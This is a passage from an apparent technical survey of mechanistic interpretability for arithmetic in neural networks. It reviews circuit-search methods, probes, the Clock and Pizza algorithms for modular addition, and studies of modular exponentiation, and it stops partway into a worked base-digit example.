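Testing every subset is impossible, since 100 components have about 10³⁰ of them. The usual shortcut is the greedy search described in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, known as ACDC:

1. Choose a task, a list of components or connections, and a threshold τ.
2. Start with the whole network as the circuit.
3. Patch one connection and measure how much the output changes.
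4. If the change is smaller than τ, leave the connection patched for good. Otherwise restore it.
5. Go on to the next connection until none is left to test.

A higher τ gives a smaller but less faithful circuit. Small losses can also add up, because each removal is tested on a circuit that earlier removals have damaged.

When a search removes heads one at a time, the circuit it finds depends on the order in which it tests them. Suppose head A can supply the carry alone, while heads B and C can supply it only together. If the search tests A first, it discards A, because B and C still supply the carry, and it must then keep both. If it tests B first, it discards B and then C, because A still supplies the carry. Both circuits are minimal, since neither can lose another head and still supply the carry, but the first is twice as large as the second. A circuit that passes the minimality test is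 therefore not necessarily the smallest one.

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, used a more careful version on Llama-3-8B. They had already restricted the model so that its last token could attend to other tokens in only two layers, which have 64 attention heads between them. In each round they tested every remaining head and removed the one whose removal did the least damage. On sums of three numbers, accuracy was still 95.5% after 59 removals. Removing the last five heads one by one lowered it to 93.0%, 64.5%, 8.5%, 1.5% and 0.5%. Three of these five heads attended to the first, second and third number respectively, which fits the idea that they carry the operands to the last token.

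This version has no fixed order, but it needs 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 tests, compared with 64 for a single sweep. It can still produce the wrong circuit, because it never restores a head it removed early.

Gradient methods need less computation. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) describes a method that uses gradient descent to adjust a mask over all connections at once. It exactly recovered the circuits of two transformers compiled from known programs, and it scaled to a model with 13 billion parameters. Simpler gradient estimates can perform poorly. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits from one such method recovered only 2–15% of the model's accuracy on a language task in models above 160 million parameters, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79–99%.

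### A circuit for the sine

Van Breda and Acar applied circuit search to symbolic regression, the task of finding a formula that fits a set of data points. They studied NeSymReS, a transformer whose encoder reads the points and whose decoder writes the formula one symbol at a time, putting each operator before its inputs. For x₁ + sin(x₂), the decoder should write +, x₁, sin, x₂. They looked for the parts of the encoder that make the model write a given operator, such as sin.

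For each operator, they collected 500 equations that the model could reconstruct, excluding any with closely related operators. For example, no equation in the sine set contained a cosine. They used 100 equations to search for a circuit and the other 400 to test it. The circuit had to perform within 10 percentage points of the full model, and patching it had to push performance below 25%.

Their search, PATCHES, avoids a fixed order by evaluating whole circuits. It draws 40 candidates at random, scores them, shifts the odds towards the best ones, and repeats this for 250 generations. The score to minimise is

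$$F(C) = \lvert C \rvert + 100 \sum_i \max(0,\ T_i - S_i(C))$$

where |C| is the number of components, S the circuit's performance on each measure and T the required level. Missing a required level by 0.05 costs as much as five extra components. A last pass then looks for single components that can still go.

In 22 of 24 settings, a greedy search found a larger circuit than PATCHES did. In one logarithm setting, the greedy circuit had 87 components and the PATCHES circuit had 50. The two exceptions were a tangent setting, where both circuits had 66 components, and one of the four sine settings, where the greedy circuit had 56 and the PATCHES circuit had 57.

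The table tracks the 57-component sine circuit, which van Breda and Acar found by replacing components with their average activation over 1,000 equations. The model keeps several candidate formulas as it writes, so they mainly checked whether sin was among its three most likely next symbols. The last column is a normalised logit for sin.

| What stays intact | Sine ranked first | In the top two | In the top three | Logit score |
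|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 73% | 83% | 100% | 0.70 |
| Nothing in the encoder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.00 |
| The 57 components only | 70% | 79% | 100% | 0.51 |
| Everything except the 57 components | – | – | 0% | 0.00 |

The circuit passes all three tests when judged by accuracy, but it would fail if judged by logits because its score is 0.19 below the full model's. A separate search that used logits found a smaller sine circuit, with 52 components, that ranked sine first more often (79%).

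Van Breda and Acar prefer accuracy because it measures what a user sees. One of their logarithm circuits supports this preference, since it passed the tests on logits but never ranked the logarithm first, which the full model did in 31% of cases.

### Why the replacement matters

Van Breda and Acar found 28 circuits for eight operators, of which 13 met all three criteria. For the four operators on which they tried every kind of replacement (sine, cosine, tangent and logarithm), success depended heavily on what they put in place of the original activation:

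| Replacement | Circuits that met all criteria |
|---|---|
| Average over many equations | 8 of 8 |
| Average over versions of the equation with other operators | 2 of 8 |
| Version with one closely related operator | 0 of 4 |

The last method often failed before the search began. When the researchers replaced every component's activation with its activation for a cosine, sine was still among the model's top three symbols 70% of the time. A cosine curve is a shifted sine curve, so the data points probably still suggest a sine. If patching the whole encoder leaves performance at 70%, patching a circuit within it is unlikely to lower it below 25%. The researchers recommend checking this baseline before searching for a circuit.

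They prefer averages, which suppressed the sine completely, gave smaller circuits and only need to be computed once. But averages also remove all other information about the equation, so a circuit found this way will include components that the encoder needs to read any data points, even if they have nothing to do with the sine. Averages also failed for addition and multiplication. These operators are so common that the model wrote them even with every component averaged, so the search returned an empty circuit.

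### Direct logit attribution and probes

Ranking components individually is simpler than searching for a circuit. A common way to do this is direct logit attribution, which uses the fact that the final residual stream is a sum. Leaving aside normalisation, a component that adds the vector h at the last position contributes

$$\text{DLA}(h, t) = h \cdot w_t$$

to the logit of token t, where w_t is that token's column in the unembedding matrix. Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, give this definition. For example, if h = (2, 1), the column for 83 is (1, 0.5) and the column for 78 is (0.5, 1), the component adds 2.5 to one logit and 2 to the other, which favours 83 by 0.5. The method needs no patching, but it measures only direct contributions. A head that delivers the carry to a later MLP may score zero.

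Van Breda and Acar use the same name for a different procedure. They patched one component at a time, ranked the components by the change in the logit, and then restored them to a fully patched model in that order. For the sine, restoring the first 50 had no effect, and they had to restore almost the whole encoder to reach the required level. This is a good argument against building circuits from single-component effects, which miss components that work only together. It is not evidence against the standard projection, which can't be applied directly here because the encoder's output passes through the decoder first.

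They also trained small nonlinear probes on individual components to predict whether an equation contained the operator, using ten components from each circuit and ten from outside it. For the 57-component sine circuit, the probes averaged 94% accuracy on components inside the circuit and 93% on those outside. The difference was statistically significant in only 2 of 28 comparisons, both for the logarithm (96% against 88%), and we would expect one or two such results by chance. With ten components on each side, the comparison could have missed small differences. But the operator was easy to decode even from components outside the circuit, so probing would have been a poor way to identify the circuit's components.

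### What a circuit of half the network explains

The circuits contain 47 to 91 components, or 40–78% of those searched. Van Breda and Acar attribute their size to the model's small vocabulary of about 20 symbols, which they think makes it spread information widely. The averaging may be another reason. Small vocabularies do not always lead to large circuits, as the sparse circuit in Darade and Thorat's base-digit networks shows.

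The model can write a sine using a circuit of 57 components, without the other half of the encoder, but the study doesn't explain how. It assigns no function to any component, and the circuits for sine, cosine and tangent are no more similar to one another than to those for other operators. Completeness also means little at this size, because patching any half of an encoder might stop it from recognising a sine. The natural comparison would be with random sets of 57 components, but the paper reports none.

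All the test equations contain the operator being studied, so a circuit that wrote sin for every input would look perfectly faithful. Something like this may have happened with the logarithm, where one circuit ranked the correct operator first in 66% of cases, compared with 31% for the full model. Van Breda and Acar's own inequality would rule out a difference that large, but they penalise a circuit only for doing worse than the full model. They also found that circuits wrote the right operator in up to 23% of the cases where the full model had failed. They take this as a sign of specialisation, but a bias towards the operator would have the same effect. Testing the sine circuit on equations without a sine would distinguish the two explanations.

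### Arithmetic circuits in language models

Researchers have described circuits for arithmetic in more detail, partly because they know what each component might be computing. In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) patched the output of each attention and MLP block in GPT-J on arithmetic questions with two operands. The blocks with large effects were the first MLP at the operands and, at the last token, attention in layers 11 to 18 and MLPs around layer 20.

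To find out what these blocks carry, they compared ordinary pairs of questions with pairs that have the same result, such as 25+7 and 14+18. A block that carries operands should have an effect in both cases, while one that carries the result should have an effect only when the result changes. The effect of the late MLPs fell sharply when the result stayed the same, but the effects of the most influential attention layers hardly changed. Attention therefore seems to bring the operands to the last token, where the MLPs compute the result from them.

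Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined those MLPs neuron by neuron, mainly in Llama-3-8B. They first patched components to find a circuit, which contained most MLPs and only a few attention heads, then replaced everything outside it with averages. They measured its faithfulness as

$$F(C) = \frac{NL(C) - NL(\varnothing)}{NL(M) - NL(\varnothing)}$$

where NL is the logit of the correct answer divided by the largest logit, and ∅ means that every component is averaged. The circuit scored 0.96 on average. This is not the same as 96% accuracy. If NL is 0.5 with everything averaged and 0.98 for the circuit, F is 0.96, but the correct answer still has a lower logit than some wrong one.

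Linear probes could recover the answer at the last token from layer 16 onwards, so Nikankin and colleagues patched individual neurons in the later MLPs. About 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. They plotted each neuron's activity against the two operands and found many simple patterns. One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, such as 226−68, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to results with a given remainder, or to operands in a certain range.

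Each neuron slightly favours a set of results, and the correct result gets the most support overall, so no single neuron determines the answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They assigned a neuron to a heuristic if the prompts that most activated it overlapped enough with those the heuristic predicts, and classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator this way.

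The remainder neurons are consistent with the periodic features that Zhou and colleagues found in GPT-2-XL. Nikankin and colleagues consider those features one part of a larger mechanism. The 91% figure depends on a chosen overlap of 0.6 and on a list of patterns drawn up after looking at the neurons, so it is a better measure of how regular the neurons are than of how much of the calculation the heuristics explain.

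### Changes of notation

If a circuit performs addition, it should also work when the same problem appears in words. Mamidanna and colleagues tested this with their restricted version of Llama-3-8B. In the early layers, they replaced each token's activation with its average over prompts that had the same token in the same place, which removed information about the other numbers. The last token could then read from other tokens only in layers 15 and 16. They measured faithfulness as accuracy on problems that the full model solves.

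| Form of the addition problem | Full model's accuracy | Faithfulness of the restricted model |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols | 96.2% | 85.4% |
| "The sum of … and … is" | 100% | 100% |
| Story about two people's cookies | 99.8% | 0.5% |
| Python program | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The model evidently needs earlier communication between tokens to work out which calculation a story or program requires. It is unclear whether it also does the addition itself differently.

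In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) instead studied neurons in the later layers of three Llama-3 models. They ranked neurons separately for symbols, word problems and Python code, then selected those that ranked highly in all three. With attention and the early layers intact, a few hundred of these shared neurons per layer were nearly enough to perform addition and subtraction. Removing them hurt performance far more than removing random neurons. The two studies are compatible because a model may process the problem in different ways and still use many of the same neurons to produce the answer.

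Naganna and colleagues also took problems that Llama-3-8B solved in another form but not in symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Patching about 50 neurons per layer corrected over 97% of errors in addition and subtraction and 80–85% in multiplication, while patching random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures come from different activity in a shared circuit.

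The experiment supports a weaker conclusion. The donor and recipient have the same operands and therefore the same answer, and the patched layers include those where the donor has already computed it. Copying the finished answer would correct the errors just as well. Patching from a donor with different operands and checking whether the model then gives the donor's answer could separate these explanations.

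The neurons' functions were less stable than their membership in the circuit. On average, 30.6% of the shared neurons had exactly the same heuristic labels in all three forms. The figure was 53.9% for addition and 20.1% for multiplication. But for a typical pair of forms, three quarters of a neuron's labels appeared in both.

### Solved examples in the prompt

A solved example can help a model with a similar problem, which raises the question of what the circuit takes from it. Polyakov, Hepting and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability Analysis of Arithmetic In-Context Learning in Large Language Models*, studied this with three-number problems such as 6+6+3, preceded by an example like 1+3+4=8. One example raised Pythia-12B's accuracy from 28.3% to 52.1%. They kept only the problems that the model solved with the example and failed without it, so accuracy started at 100%, and then altered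 the example:

| Change to the example | Accuracy | Effect of patching the first MLP at the example's result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 3.16 |
| Wrong result (15) | 37.4% | 2.53 |
| Correct result as a word (eight) | 30.6% | 1.53 |
| Wrong result as a word (fifteen) | 29.2% | 1.38 |
| Unrelated symbol as the result | 0% | 0.71 |

Polyakov and colleagues conclude that the format of the example matters more than its correctness. The patching effects support this, but the accuracies barely do. A wrong result in the example lowered accuracy nearly as much as a result written in words, and part of the drop from words occurred because the model then answered in the wrong format. The test also used only problems that the model had solved with one exact prompt, which makes any change to that prompt look harmful.

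The better evidence comes from averaging the outputs of 30 influential attention heads over many examples with different operations, so the average can contain little information about any particular calculation. Adding this average to Pythia-12B's residual stream on problems without an example raised accuracy on numerals from 48.6% to 64.3%, as much as a real example did. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same procedure with 10 heads raised accuracy from 30.0% to 55.0%, while a real example raised it to 76.7%. Llama may use information in the example beyond its format, or the 10 heads may not capture all of the format.

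### Comparison circuits in different models

Bhardia and colleagues asked whether different models compare numbers with the same circuit. They gave six models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" and patched attention heads between prompts with the numbers swapped. In Qwen2.5-3B, two heads in layer 24 had the largest effects, 0.37 and 0.20, and the next largest was 0.07. They found similar heads in three other Qwen models. They report that in Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B the computation is spread over many heads.

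The paper's own figures support this contrast only for Gemma, whose three strongest heads had effects of 0.08, 0.07 and 0.07. Llama's two strongest heads had effects of 0.23 and 0.09, a wider gap than between Qwen2.5-7B's top two, at 0.22 and 0.13.

Bhardia and colleagues also argue that the important heads in the Qwen models compute the comparison, whereas those in Llama and Gemma only pass it on. They plotted activations along the two main directions of variation. "Yes" and "no" cases separated only after the important heads in the Qwen models, but before them in Llama and Gemma. Activations can encode a quantity that doesn't show up in those two directions, so a linear probe would have been a better test.

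A Qwen head could also be copying a result from another position. Hindupur and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct compares two-digit numbers in the MLPs of layers 14 and 15, at the position of the second number. The strongest head that Bhardia and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-7B is in layer 18 and writes to the last position. The two studies used different prompts, but this head may well be copying a comparison made in the earlier layers. Patching only those MLP outputs at the second number and checking whether the head's output changes would settle the matter. Holding those outputs fixed while patching the head would leave the question open, because the head would still deliver the donor's result.

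## From located information to a claim about the algorithm

Suppose patching shows that one MLP supplies the answer to an addition problem, and a probe can read the sum from that MLP's output. The researcher then knows where the sum appears and that the network uses it. But the MLP could have looked the sum up in a stored table or computed it from remainders. To tell which, the researcher needs a formula for what each component computes and evidence that the components follow it. The fullest attempt to provide both concerns Nanda and colleagues' one-layer network, which adds two numbers modulo 113.

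### Addition as rotation

The numbers from 0 to p − 1 can sit at evenly spaced points on a circle, with a at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. The frequency k is a whole number, and consecutive numbers lie k steps apart. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and full turns don't change the position on the circle, just as multiples of p don't change the sum modulo p.

A network stores coordinates rather than angles, so it needs the addition formulas for the cosine and sine:

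$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Both require multiplying something that depends on a by something that depends on b, which no linear step can do. The network then scores every candidate answer c:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b modulo p. For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so this last step is linear and the output matrices can perform it.

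Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, with k = 1 and steps of 51.4 degrees. The 5 has the coordinates (−0.22, −0.97) and the 4 has (−0.90, −0.43). The formulas give a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of 0.97, which is the position of 2, the correct answer. The scores are:

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
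| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the correct answer leads by only 0.38. With two, it leads by 1.60, because the wrong answers that score well at one frequency score badly at the other. A single frequency gives an even smaller lead modulo 113, where an answer that is off by 8 still scores 0.998 at frequency 14, though it scores −0.99 at frequency 35.

### Evidence that a network does this

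Nanda and colleagues first looked for periodic structure by applying a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves, to the embedding matrix. Only 6 of the 56 possible frequencies had notable weight, and the later parts of the network used 5 of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The attention weights and the neurons also rose and fell periodically with the inputs. As in language models, periodic structure alone is weak evidence that the network uses it to compute.

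The readout is stronger evidence. The product of the MLP's output matrix and the unembedding matrix maps 512 neurons to 113 logits. Its rank is almost exactly 10, out of a possible 113. The ten components are a cosine wave and a sine wave over the candidate answers for each of the five frequencies, and the remainder has under 0.55% of the matrix's norm. Each wave corresponds to a direction in the MLP's activations, and the formula predicts that the value along that direction is a multiple of cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)). These predictions explained 93% to 98% of the variance along those directions. A weighted sum of five cosines, with only the five weights fitted, explained 95% of the variance in all 1.4 million logits.

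The same pattern held for individual neurons. A degree-two polynomial in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance in 433 of the 512 neurons.

Finally, the researchers replaced parts of the network with the formula and measured the loss, which is low when the network gives the correct answer a high probability. Giving all 113 answers equal probability would result in a loss of 4.73.

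| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 433 neurons follow their fitted polynomials | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| MLP keeps only the terms in cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) | 0.55 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Five fitted cosines replace the logits | 0.47 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Only the ten readout directions stay | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Everything but the ten readout directions stays | 5.27 |

Three of the replacements improved the network, so much of what the formula omits seems to be noise.

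Finding periods in the embeddings resembles probing for digits on a circle, and deleting the ten directions resembles removing a probe's direction. Reading the rank of the output matrix differs from the earlier methods because it requires no prompts, donors or labels. Replacement by a formula also goes further than patching, because the researcher has to calculate the inserted value. A patch can succeed even if the researcher has no idea how the network arrived at that value.

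Four networks trained from other seeds followed the same formula with three or four frequencies each, but the frequencies mostly differed. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies a simpler network without attention and attributes such differences to the random starting weights, which determine the frequencies that training strengthens.

The formula doesn't specify where the network multiplies. Attention can do it, because a head multiplies its attention weight by the content it copies, and the two can depend on different things. Two of the four heads multiply this way, one at frequency 35 and one at frequency 52. The other two copy nearly the same content, and their weights on the first number add up to about 1, so together they output the plain sum of the content from a and the content from b. At frequencies 14, 41 and 42, the MLP therefore has to compute the products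 from this sum.

### The clock and the pizza

A network can add in this way at every frequency. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which could not multiply. Both learned the task perfectly. The paper calls the method that uses the addition formulas the Clock, and reports a second method, the Pizza, in the network with constant attention.

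The Pizza starts from the midpoint of the two numbers on the circle:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(E_a + E_b) = \cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, and these lines cut the disc into slices. To find the answer, the network has to double the midpoint's angle. It can do this with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and the MLP's neurons can easily form absolute values. The score for c is then roughly

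$$\left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first depends on how far apart the two numbers lie on the circle. These four pairs all sum to 2 modulo 7, and the table gives the score for 2 at k = 1:

| Pair | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 + 4 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 0 + 2 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 3 + 6 | 1 | 0.22 |

The Pizza is least certain when the numbers are nearly opposite each other, because their midpoint is then close to the centre.

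To tell the two algorithms apart, Zhong and colleagues measured the spread of the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same difference a − b and divided it by the spread among all pairs. This ratio, which they call distance irrelevance, should be near 0 for the Pizza. It was 0.17 in the network with constant attention and 0.85 in the other. They also compared the gradients of a logit with respect to the two embeddings. These should be identical in the Pizza, which uses only the sum of the embeddings, and different in the Clock. Their similarity was 99% in the network with constant attention and 33% in the other.

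The first test is stronger evidence against the Pizza than for the Clock. An exact Clock would give the correct answer the same logit for every pair, so both spreads would be zero and the ratio would be undefined. The ratio of 0.85 therefore comes from variation that the Clock formula doesn't predict.

The researchers also fitted both formulas to the constant-attention network, keeping only one circle of the embedding. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits, but the Clock formula, which was wrong for this network, still explained 75%. A good fit is therefore weak evidence for a formula until a rival has been fitted to the same logits.

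In architectures between the two, the algorithm changed from Pizza to Clock as the share of learned attention grew. Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had circular embeddings. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left how these networks solve the task for later work.

### One algorithm or two

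Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute the division. They examined the inputs to all MLP neurons that shared a frequency in the two published networks. If attention had already added the angles, these inputs would lie on a circle. In both networks they filled a disc, as midpoints do, and two dimensions accounted for over 99% of their variation. The researchers found much the same pattern in hundreds of newly trained networks with either kind of attention, and conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

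The heads in Nanda and colleagues' network partly support them, since three of the network's five frequencies reach the MLP as a plain sum. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid, 2026) also partly supports them, with a later measurement on the same network. Fuentes and colleagues fed in continuous points instead of whole numbers, moved the first point slightly, and tracked the MLP's contribution to the logits. Exact multiplication would turn a tiny circle of inputs into another circle, but the trained network turned it into an ellipse, with a typical ratio between the axes of 1.9 to 2.6, depending on the frequency.

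An ideal Pizza would give a ratio of exactly 2, because it doubles the midpoint's angle without changing its distance from the centre. Other functions could produce similar ratios, so this evidence is only suggestive. At frequency 14, the network's map also flipped orientation in some places, all of them at or next to a pair of opposite inputs, where the Pizza is weakest.

The outputs of the two published networks still differ. A shared starting point in the MLP doesn't explain why distance matters so much more in one than in the other.

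*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) treats the Clock and the Pizza as two implementations of one abstract algorithm. It compares this algorithm to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how a number can be identified by its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors to use, so each frequency instead picks out a group of answers that lie close together on its circle, and only the correct answer belongs to every group. The paper proves that the number of frequencies needed for the correct answer to score well above the others grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

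They find that a first-layer neuron's value before the nonlinearity is roughly a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*. Nanda and colleagues found products, but the two results are compatible because Nanda and colleagues measured neurons after the nonlinearity, which can create products from a sum.

Whether networks learn one algorithm or two thus depends partly on the level of description. The abstract description fits more networks but predicts less about each. For example, the Pizza formula predicts low scores for pairs on opposite sides of a circle, but the abstract description doesn't. A researcher who wants to predict errors or the effects of patches needs the more detailed description.

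### Choosing between two formulas

Choosing between rival algorithms is easier when they compute different intermediate values. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, trained a one-layer transformer to compute a² − b² modulo 113. The model could square both numbers and subtract, or it could multiply a + b by a − b.

Their method, circuit probing, freezes the network and learns which weights of one attention block or MLP to switch off. The weights that remain are the circuit, and the method tries to make their outputs cluster by the value of a chosen intermediate variable. A penalty on the circuit's size removes weights that don't help, so the circuit should end up empty if the block doesn't compute the variable. The researchers then test whether the clusters identify the variable's value on new inputs, and how removing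 the circuit changes the network's behavior.

The table gives results for the attention block, in percent. The original network was 100% accurate.

| Test | a² | −b² | a + b | a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit probe's accuracy | 99 | 99 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear probe's accuracy | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Success when swapping in a donor's value | 98 | 99 | 1 | 1 |
| Network's accuracy without the circuit | 0.8 | 0.9 | 100 | 100 |
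| Network's accuracy after erasing what a linear probe could use | 1.8 | 1.8 | 35.3 | 35.2 |

The circuits for a + b and a − b were empty, so removing them changed nothing. The last row shows why results from removal need caution. Erasing a + b lowered the network's performance by 65 percentage points, even though no probe could detect a + b there.

The second and third rows are weaker evidence than they seem, because they don't distinguish a² from a. A probe that can identify all 113 numbers can also map each one to its square, and patching in a from a donor input changes the answer exactly as patching in a² would. So these results also fit a network that has only copied a and b, which could then compute (a + b)(a − b).

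The circuit probe is more informative because its final classifier sees only one example of each square. For example, 4 and 109 both have the square 16 modulo 113. If the circuit's output only identified the number, a classifier that had seen 4 would fail on 109, and accuracy would be about 50%. Accuracy was 99%, so numbers with the same square must produce similar outputs. The network also learned to compute a² faster than an untrained network did, but learned to compute a + b more slowly.

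The search for weights used every value of a, so it might have found weights under which 4 and 109 happen to look alike. Repeating the search with arbitrary pairs of numbers, instead of pairs with equal squares, would test this. Even if the network does square its inputs, it still has to subtract b² from a² modulo 113. This is modular addition again, which the network could do with a Clock, a Pizza or some other algorithm.

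### How many explanations fit one network

The Clock and the Pizza explain different networks. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) asked whether a single network has only one explanation. The researchers chose networks small enough to check every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR has many equivalent formulas, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a".

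They first listed every circuit that computed XOR perfectly by itself, and found 85. They then labelled the neurons in each circuit with logic gates consistent with their activations. Each circuit had about 536 such labellings on average.

Starting from the formulas gave no unique answer either. The researchers took two formulas for XOR and searched for neurons whose activations could stand for the intermediate steps. They required every patch to change the output as the formula predicted, an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. This left 159 possible ways to match neurons to steps, with some for each formula.

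Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates.

These numbers probably overstate the problem for arithmetic. XOR has four possible inputs, so a gate label only has to fit four cases, whereas the formula for modular addition has to fit 12,769 inputs with few adjustable numbers. The count of perfect circuits also isn't limited to minimal ones. But the result shows that perfect scores on the usual tests are not enough to single out an algorithm, and unlike Sutter and colleagues' theorem, it doesn't rely on arbitrarily flexible maps.

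Méloux and colleagues say that several explanations may be acceptable if the goal is to predict or control the network. To find out which algorithm it runs, they recommend testing an explanation against several criteria at once. Nanda and colleagues did roughly this with weights, neurons and replacements.

A smaller question is whether two networks work alike. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) tests this without naming the algorithm. The method alters parts of each network that don't matter for the task, then checks whether the network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. Sun and Toneva tried it on six hand-built algorithms, four that sort and two that count, for deciding whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Agreement was high for networks with the same algorithm,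 averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and was 0.01 between sorting and counting. Such a test could show that two networks differ before anyone understands either.

### Modular exponentiation

By these standards, much less is known about how transformers compute powers. In *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025) trained four-layer encoder-decoder models to compute aᵇ modulo c, with a and b up to a million and c up to 100. The best model was about 80% accurate.

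During training, accuracy for the moduli 23, 46, 69 and 92, the multiples of 23 in the range, rose from about 20% to 100% within 25 epochs. The model probably learned to compute powers modulo 23 and combined the result with remainders it could already compute. For example, parity and the remainder modulo 23 together determine the remainder modulo 46. The pattern suggests that these moduli share a computation, but it doesn't show how that computation works. The model could even be using a lookup table of about 500 entries, because a^b modulo 23 depends only on a modulo 23 and, if a is not a multiple of 23, on b modulo 22.

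Africa and colleagues looked for structure in the embeddings of the numbers 1 to 100 just before and after this jump. They projected the embeddings onto the two or three main directions of variation and coloured them by parity, primality, number of divisors and other properties. Before the jump, the embeddings formed six separate clusters, but none of these properties clearly accounted for them. Afterwards, the embeddings had moved towards the centre. These plots reveal little about the algorithm, because two or three directions can miss most of a representation that, like the one for modular addition, uses ten. The colours also didn't include the remainder modulo 23, which the jump suggests is the relevant quantity.

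Researchers can also miss structure when the numbers are in the wrong order. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 6, add their places in this list, 2 and 3, and take the fifth entry, 5, which is 12 modulo 7. These places are called discrete logarithms, and they turn multiplication into addition. Earlier studies of modular multiplication kept the numbers in their ordinary order and reported no sparse set of frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) instead analyses a transformer trained on this task using waves over the discrete logarithms. Exponentiation might also need a new order, and a different one for each modulus.

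Africa and colleagues ran the patching experiment on 100 pairs of prompts with ordinary powers, where aᵇ is smaller than c and the modulus has no effect. They report that the eight self-attention heads in the decoder's last layer were enough for full accuracy. They conclude that the model has a specialised circuit for exponentiation and that the earlier layers are almost unnecessary.

The experiment doesn't support this. With c at most 100, there are only 15 cases in which a and b are both at least 2 and aᵇ is below c, so the model could have memorised them. The patches also covered only the decoder's self-attention. They left intact the encoder, the MLPs and the decoder's attention to the encoder, through which the operands normally reach the decoder. Every answer fits in one token, so the patched heads could attend to little besides the symbols before it.

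The description of the test is also unclear. The researchers reportedly patched all the selected heads at once. If they overwrote these heads with activations from other prompts and accuracy stayed the same, the heads were unimportant rather than sufficient.

A more informative study could fix c at 23 and start with the first step that any method needs. The model reads numbers in base 1000, so it reads 750,178 as the tokens 750 and 178. Since 1000 leaves a remainder of 11 on division by 23, the model has to compute 11 × 750 + 178 modulo 23, which is 10. A probe could look for this remainder in the encoder, and a patch could replace it with the remainder of another number. If the answer changed to the corresponding power, the researcher could look for b modulo 22 in the same way and test whether the model combines the two remainders through discrete logarithms or a stored table.

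## A worked study of digits in another base, where probes and patching disagree

Darade and Thorat chose a task with a closed formula, used probes to find the formula's steps in their networks, and then intervened on the networks to test whether they used those steps. The probes and the interventions led to different conclusions about the same three networks.

### The task and the staged algorithm

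In base 16, the number 255 has two digits, both equal to 15, because 255 = 15·16 + 15. The network receives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, counted from the right starting at 0, and has to output the digit at that position. This digit is the coefficient of B^D when N is written in base B. The formula ⌊N/B^D⌋ mod B suggests computing it in stages:

| D | B^D | N/B^D | Rounded down | Remainder on division by 16 |
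|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 255 | 255 | 15 |
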